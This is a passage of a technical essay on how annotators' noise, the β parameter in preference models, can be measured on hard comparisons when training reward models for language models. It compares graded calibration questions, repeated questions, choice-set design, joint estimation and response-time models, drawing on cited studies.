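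A wrong β also does little harm if the system only needs to know which option is better and can collect many answers. As long as annotators are right more than half the time, the majority will eventually favour the better option, whatever β the system assumes. But at a gap of 1 and β = 0.5, it takes about 43 independent answers for the majority to be as reliable as one answer from an annotator with β = 3.

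If annotators are wrong more than half the time, no single β can help. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained language models on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information). The simulated preferences favored the biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. On the larger of the two datasets, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training and about 1.7% afterwards, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

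They then let β depend on each answer. A language model estimated the probability D that the chosen reply reflected a bias, and they set

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half and k controls how quickly it falls. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. To see why, suppose three annotators choose the biased reply and one chooses the correct one. With any fixed β, the biased reply is ahead by a net two votes. If β is 0.1 for the three biased choices and 0.9 for the correct one, the evidence for the correct reply is three times as strong.

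However, Horter and colleagues' β depends on which answer the annotator gave, so their method does more than measure noise more accurately. The language model that judges bias also partly supplies the right answers. For the four types of bias on which the model's accuracy was below 55%, the method improved results by at most one percentage point.

Even if the majority is right on every comparison, the learned reward can be wrong about options that nobody has compared. It depends on whether β is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If it is, the error changes only the scale of the reward, not the order of the options. (The scale can still matter in language model training, where developers often balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model.)

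If β differs between kinds of comparison, a common scale cannot correct the error. Suppose annotators care about accuracy twice as much as formatting, but mistakes are hard to spot and poor formatting is obvious. The system assumes β = 3 throughout and collects many answers:

| One step better in | True gap | True β | Annotators who pick the better reply | Gap the system infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
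| Accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.17 |
| Formatting | 0.5 | 3 | 82% | 0.5 |

The system gets the direction right in both cases, but it scores a better formatted reply 0.33 above a more accurate one, whereas the annotators would prefer the more accurate reply by 0.5 if they noticed the difference. Neither collecting more answers of the same kind nor changing β will correct this, because any single β gives formatting three times the weight of accuracy.

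The advice to err low does not help here either. If the designer gives accuracy comparisons their own β but sets it at 0.25, half its true value, the system will infer a gap of 2 and give accuracy four times the weight of formatting instead of twice. A chatbot trained on that reward would accept too much bad formatting for a small gain in accuracy. To weight the two correctly, the designer needs to know how much noisier people are about accuracy than about formatting, which a β measured on obvious questions does not show.

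## Calibration designs that measure noise on hard comparisons

To measure annotator noise on hard comparisons, a designer has to collect answers to some of them and check those answers against an answer key, the same annotator's earlier answers, a fitted model of the annotator's tastes, other annotators' answers, or response times. Each check works only under an assumption about hard comparisons that easy questions cannot test.

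### Graded calibration questions

The smallest change to ordinary calibration is to keep the known answers but vary the difficulty. In Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment, for example, the cheaper plan was the right answer however many fees people had to add up. For chatbot replies, a designer could plant one, two or four factual errors in copies of a correct reply and ask annotators to compare the copies. The difference in the number of errors roughly measures the gap in quality between two copies, if annotators consider the errors equally serious.

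Closeness and complexity should vary separately. If every close pair is also a trade-off, nobody can tell which of the two caused the extra errors. The designer then fits a curve with a lapse rate, a β and a difficulty term:

P(correct) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × σ(β × e^(−δh) × Δ).

Here h measures complexity, from 0 for a pair with a dominated option to nearly 1 for an evenly balanced trade-off. δ sets how quickly β falls as complexity rises. If δ = 0, the same β applies to every comparison. Very easy questions determine λ, and the rest determine β and δ.

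With three unknowns, the curve can pass close to almost any results at three levels of difficulty, so a good fit proves little. The designer should leave the hardest level out of the fit and use the curve to predict it. Suppose all the pairs have a gap of 1, and the fit gives λ = 0.04, β = 3 and δ = 1. The curve then predicts 93% accuracy at h = 0, 85% at h = 0.5 and 76% at a held-out level of h = 0.9. If annotators get only 65 of 100 held-out questions right, the extrapolation has failed, because their β at that level is about 0.65 instead of the predicted 1.2.

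The standard error of an observed accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/n), so at 70% accuracy, 100 questions give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The resulting estimate of β is still imprecise. If the gap is 0.5 and nobody lapses, 70 right answers out of 100 imply a β of 1.7, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.5.

With four levels and 100 questions per level, each annotator answers 400 questions. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips, so 400 such comparisons would take about half an hour at most. The same number would take 33 hours if the annotator needed five minutes to compare each pair of long chatbot replies.

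Choosing the right hard questions can considerably reduce the number needed. The table shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that β has halved from 1 to 0.5, if the prediction from the easier levels is exact and there are no lapses.

| Gap on the hard questions | Accuracy if β = 1 | Accuracy if β = 0.5 | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | about 510 |
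| 1 | 73% | 62% | about 140 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | about 45 |

Detecting the fall in β takes less than a tenth as many questions when the trade-offs have a gap of 2 as when they have a gap of 0.5. Complicated questions with wide gaps are therefore better than those with narrow gaps for testing whether complexity makes people noisier.

Twenty annotators who answer five hard questions each provide 100 answers in total. That is enough to estimate the average fall in accuracy, but five answers per annotator are far too few to tell whether annotators rank the same on hard questions as on easy ones. Even with 100 hard questions each, the ranking is imprecise. If annotators' true accuracy on hard questions has a standard deviation of 5 points, sampling error adds nearly as much variation. A perfect correlation between easy and hard accuracy would then be measured as about 0.74, even if the easy scores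 had no error.

This design can measure noise only on questions with known answers, however hard they are. Annotators who reliably notice planted errors may still be inconsistent when weighing a kind reply against a frank one, a comparison that has no answer key.

### Repeated questions

Asking a question twice needs no answer key. Suppose an annotator has a fixed preference between two options and reports the opposite with probability e, independently each time. The two answers differ if the first is a slip and the second is not, or the other way round, so

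P(answers differ) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

Psychologists call this the true-and-error model. Solving for e gives (1 − √(1 − 2R))/2, where R is the observed share of changed answers.

| Error rate e | Answers that change | Standard error of e from 100 repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 18% | 2.4 points |
| 25% | 37.5% | 4.8 points |
| 40% | 48% | 12.5 points |

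The estimate gets much worse on close comparisons because the share of changed answers flattens out as it approaches 50%. Repeats, like other answers, determine only the product βΔ, which is 1.1 at an error rate of 25%.

In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) applied the model to 102 students who chose between gambles in two sessions a week apart. They let the error rate differ between people and between choice problems. They argue that assuming one rate for every problem can make people appear to break a rule of rational choice that they actually follow.

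Pooling easy and hard questions would also distort a calibration. If e is 2% on the easy half and 25% on the hard half, 20.7% of all answers will change. The formula then gives a single error rate of 11.7%, nearly six times the true rate for the easy questions and less than half the true rate for the hard ones.

One of their tests used gambles described as urns of 100 tickets:

| | First gamble | Second gamble |
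|---|---|---|
| Top prize | 90 tickets for $96 | 85 tickets for $96 |
| Middle prize | 5 tickets for $14 | 5 tickets for $90 |
| Bottom prize | 5 tickets for $12 | 10 tickets for $12 |

The first gamble is better because it stochastically dominates the second, meaning that its chance of winning at least a given amount is never lower and is higher for some amounts. But the advantage is hard to see, perhaps because the second gamble has two large prizes and the first has only one. The median student picked the worse gamble in 69% of these tests.

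To find out how much of this was random, Birnbaum and Bahra included two versions of the question in each block of trials and assumed the same error rate for both. If p is the share of blocks in which a person truly prefers the worse gamble, then

P(worse gamble both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

The share of changed answers is still 2e(1 − e), whatever p is, so e and p can be estimated separately. The median estimates were 0.17 for e and 0.88 for p. For 39 of the 102 students, the best estimate was that they preferred the worse gamble every time. Scored against an answer key, these students would do worse than someone flipping a coin, although their error rate in reporting their own preference was moderate.

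The same article uses two hypothetical people, Jane and Joe, to show how misleading the raw score can be. Each answers both versions in 20 blocks. Jane picks the worse gamble 13 times out of 40, and Joe 12 times.

| | Worse gamble twice | Once | Never | Estimated e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 blocks | 9 blocks | 9 blocks | 0.34 |
| Joe | 4 blocks | 4 blocks | 12 blocks | 0.11 |

Jane's error rate of 0.34 would produce about 2.3 blocks in which she picked the worse gamble twice by chance, so her wrong answers could all be slips. Joe's slips would produce only about 0.25 such blocks, but he has four, so he evidently preferred the worse gamble in some blocks, perhaps before he learned to spot the better one.

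Repeats therefore detect inconsistency but miss any mistake that a person makes every time. Someone who always ignores the same fee, or always picks the more fluent reply, never changes an answer and so appears to have no noise. An answer key lets the designer separate the two kinds of mistake. Suppose an annotator answers 100 hard questions twice, changes the answer on 18% of the questions and gets 70% of all answers right. The changes imply an e of 10%. Slips alone would leave 90% of the answers right, so the annotator must hold the wrong preference on about a quarter of the questions. Asking this annotator repeatedly would average out the slips but not the wrong preferences.

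Annotators look more consistent than they are if they remember their earlier answers. If they remember and repeat their first answer on a share m of the questions, the share of answers that change falls to (1 − m) × 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. With e = 25% and m = 40%, it drops from 37.5% to 22.5%, and an estimate that ignores memory gives an error rate of 13%. In their second study, Birnbaum and Bahra put at least 107 other questions between repeats of the same question. The two versions of the dominance question also had different prizes and swapped the position of the better gamble, so that someone who always picked the first option would not look consistent.

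Both precautions have drawbacks. A long interval gives people time to change their minds, and the formula would count those changes as noise. Among students who completed at least ten blocks, the share of worse gambles chosen fell from 69% in the first two blocks to 60% in the ninth and tenth. Some people may also not see the two versions as equivalent. One student picked the worse gamble 20 times in one version and only three times out of 21 in the other, which looks more like the student saw the two questions differently than like random error.

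### Choice sets for estimating β

Another approach is to choose questions that let a fitted model separate β from a person's tastes. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) tested this by simulating people who chose between gambles. Each simulated person valued a prize of x at x^α, where an α below 1 makes them risk-averse and an α above 1 makes them risk-seeking. The simulated people chose by the logistic rule, with β applied to the difference between the gambles' average values.

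The two parameters can compensate for each other, because a higher α makes every gap in utility between gambles larger and a lower β cancels the increase. One question offers a choice between a 37% chance of 18 (otherwise 41) and a 2% chance of 8 (otherwise 56). A risk-averse person with α = 0.8 and β = 0.12 picks the second gamble 74% of the time, and so does a risk-seeking person with α = 1.2 and β = 0.0188. They also give almost the same answers to another question in the set, so no realistic number of answers to the two questions could tell them apart.

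The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of 60 choices for each of three question sets. The random set could include any pair of gambles. The second set, common in earlier research, left out dominated options and pairs with very unequal average payouts. The third, called the switching set, included only pairs in which the better gamble changes somewhere between α = 0.2 and α = 2.8, so that every answer gives information about the person's taste for risk.

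| Question set | Average overestimate of β | Average error in β | Average error in α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | over 400% | 447% | 46% |
| No dominated options | over 100% | 168% | 21% |
| Switching | about 40% | 76% | 12% |

The averages are so high partly because a few runs produce enormous estimates of β, much as a perfect score on easy questions does.

When Olschewski and colleagues divided each gap by a measure of how widely the gambles' values were spread, the average error in β on the switching set fell from 76% to 24%. This rescaling also changes the model of the person, because it assumes that noise rises with the spread. The simulated people followed the same rescaled rule, so the result does not show that real people follow it.

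Even with rescaling, it took about 300 choices to reduce the average error in β to 10%, and about 900 to reduce it to 5%. Olschewski and colleagues also compared 60 different questions with 15 questions asked four times each, and found that the different questions gave equally good or better estimates, even of β. This is a reason not to use only repeated questions, but it holds for people who follow the fitted model exactly. If the model is wrong, different questions can make its errors look like noise, whereas repeats measure inconsistency without relying on a model of people's preferences.

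For chatbot replies, a switching question might pair a thorough answer with a brief one, so that the better reply depends on how much the annotator values brevity. Because these questions are trade-offs, they are a better guide to noise on other trade-offs than questions with a dominated option are, but the designer has to know the range of plausible tastes to write them. Every simulated person had the same β on all 60 questions, so the study can't show whether a β estimated from one kind of question holds for another.

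### Estimating β from the real work

A designer can also drop the calibration questions and fit the reward and every annotator's β together, using the answers to the real comparisons and looking for the values that make all those answers most probable. Annotators get a low β if their answers often contradict the reward that fits everyone else's answers.

This depends on annotators sharing a reward. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that a person's noise scale multiplies all of that person's preference weights. Without a shared reward, a noisier annotator therefore looks the same as one who cares less about everything.

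The same assumption lets designers compare noise on easy and hard questions. *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized*, a paper on escape-route choice in emergencies, notes that researchers who combine datasets can estimate how noisy each one is relative to the others. A designer could therefore assume the same reward weights for both batches and estimate how much lower β is on the hard one. If annotators' tastes differ, some of that drop will come from disagreement between them rather than noise, as may have happened in the route-choice survey by Bliemer and colleagues.

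Few annotators answer enough hard questions for a good estimate of their own β. Partial pooling compensates by pulling each person's estimate towards the average:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

τ is the standard deviation of β across annotators, and s is the standard error of the estimate of β from one annotator's answers alone. Suppose β on hard questions averages 1 with τ = 0.5, and one annotator's answers give an estimate of 2. The pooled estimate is 1.2 if s = 1 and 1.8 if s = 0.25. An annotator with β near 1 needs about 17 answers at a gap of 0.5 to reduce s to 1, and about 270 to reduce it to 0.25, according to the information formula.

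Pooling keeps a designer from trusting an annotator because of a few lucky answers, but it also hides experts until they have answered many questions. A more detailed version would assume that every annotator's β falls by a similar factor between easy and hard questions, and would use the easy answers to predict the hard ones. For annotators with few hard answers, this effectively assumes that they rank the same on hard questions as on easy ones.

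Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, learn one reliability value per annotator without known answers and without pooling. They train a language model to predict labels, such as whether a comment is a personal attack, and estimate the reliability values at the same time. Their formula is

P(annotator gives label y) = R × P(model predicts y) + (1 − R)/K,

where K is the number of possible labels and R is the annotator's reliability. (They write β for R, but it is not the noise parameter.) With two labels, this is the lapse rule with λ = 1 − R, so R takes no account of how hard a question is.

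On one dataset of comments, each with a single annotator's label, learning R raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% with the smaller of the two language models tested. But Ghiasvand and colleagues had built the annotator pool from the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least, so knowing the annotators' reliability was unusually useful. On another dataset, whose trained raters were all similarly good, the method made almost no difference.

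The learned values are least accurate when there are two labels, as in a preference comparison. In simulations with three to five labels, an annotator who was right 90% of the time had an R between 0.81 and 0.99. On a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, an annotator with the same accuracy had an R of 0.28 when the other two annotators were right only 10% of the time. Half of all guesses are right on such questions, so if the language model is always right, 90% accuracy should give an R of 0.8, and an R of 0.28 corresponds to 64% accuracy. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the model's predictions are hardest to tell apart from random guesses when there are two labels.

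The formula also has no value of R for annotators who do worse than guessing, because R = 0 already means guessing. It gave the other two annotators an R of 0. Yet someone who is wrong on 90% of two-choice questions provides as much information as someone who is right on 90%, once the learner knows to reverse the answers.

The method still ranked the good annotator first, and the trained model answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.3% when training ignored who gave each label. So on two-choice questions, R is more useful for ranking annotators than for estimating how often they err. These results depended on letting R change quickly during training, as accuracy was only 42% at a fifth of the chosen learning rate.

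Ghiasvand and colleagues list the fixed R as a limitation and suggest making it depend on the question. They tested a separate R for each annotator on each of three datasets, and it outperformed ordinary training throughout. This version would represent a nurse who is unreliable on law, but not one who is reliable on easy law questions and unreliable on hard ones.

These methods, like GLAD and the root-likelihood screening test, score annotators by how well their answers fit everyone else's, so the few who notice a mistake that most miss will look noisy.

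### Response times

People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they hardly care. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes a way to use this in preference learning, based on a standard psychological model called the diffusion model. The annotator accumulates evidence about which option is better. The balance of evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the gap Δ, with random fluctuations, and the annotator answers when it reaches a boundary at a distance a on either side. The model gives

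P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + e^(−2aΔ)) and average decision time = (a/Δ) × tanh(aΔ),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the logistic rule with β = 2a, so a more cautious annotator, who waits for more evidence, has a higher β.

With a = 1, and time in the model's own units:

| Gap | Accuracy | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
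| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | over 99.9999% | 0.13 |

Decision time halves when the gap grows from 4 to 8, although no feasible number of answers could distinguish the two gaps. Decision times could therefore be used to estimate the size of the gap on an easy question, which the answer key doesn't include.

They can also separate β from Δ. If answers are coded as +1 for A and −1 for B, their average divided by the average decision time gives Δ/a, and accuracy gives aΔ. Suppose two annotators are each right 73% of the time, so their answers alone can't distinguish them, but one takes four times as long as the other. According to the model, the slower annotator has twice the β and faces a Δ half as large.

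The researchers fitted the model to people in three existing datasets, then simulated more answers and response times for each person. Given the same total answering time, a system that used both answers and response times found the person's favourite option more reliably than one that used only answers. The benefit came mainly from strong preferences. In a separate simulation, response times added little when preferences were weak, but did no harm. Response times therefore make easy questions more informative but help little with close comparisons, where noise is hardest to measure.

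These simulated people followed the diffusion model exactly. The model treats reading time as a constant, and ignoring it made little difference in the simulations. But real annotators may need minutes to read two long replies, and that time depends on the replies' length. The researchers also warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, so an answer may be slow only because someone was looking at another screen.

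A more basic problem is that the difference between two options can be large but hard to find. Suppose a misleading reply is worse than the other by 4, but the annotator gathers evidence about it only an eighth as fast as usual. They will be exactly as slow and as inaccurate as on a pair with a gap of 0.5. The model will estimate that the two replies are nearly equal in value, and the response times won't reveal the error.

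### Assumptions about hard comparisons

| Design | What it requires | What it assumes about hard comparisons | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded calibration | Hard questions with known answers and gaps | They resemble the hardest calibration questions | Kinds of difficulty absent from the calibration questions |
| Repeated questions | Two answers to each question, well apart | Preferences stay the same and slips are independent | Mistakes that a person makes every time |
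| Choice sets for estimating β | A model of how tastes vary | One β covers every question in the set | Noise that changes with difficulty |
| Joint estimation | Many answers from identified annotators | Annotators share a reward, and the noise formula is right | Mistakes that most annotators share |
| Response times | Decision times without reading or breaks | Slow answers mean small gaps | Large differences that are hard to find |

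Graded calibration is the only one of these designs with an answer key, so only it can directly show that an annotator is wrong on a hard comparison. Repeating its hardest questions addresses its main limitation in identifying the cause of the errors, and takes about 200 answers per annotator for 100 questions. For hard comparisons without a right answer, repeats are the only design in the table that can measure inconsistency without first assuming how the annotator values the options. Repeats don't measure how far apart the options are in value, so estimating β still requires an assumption about that gap.
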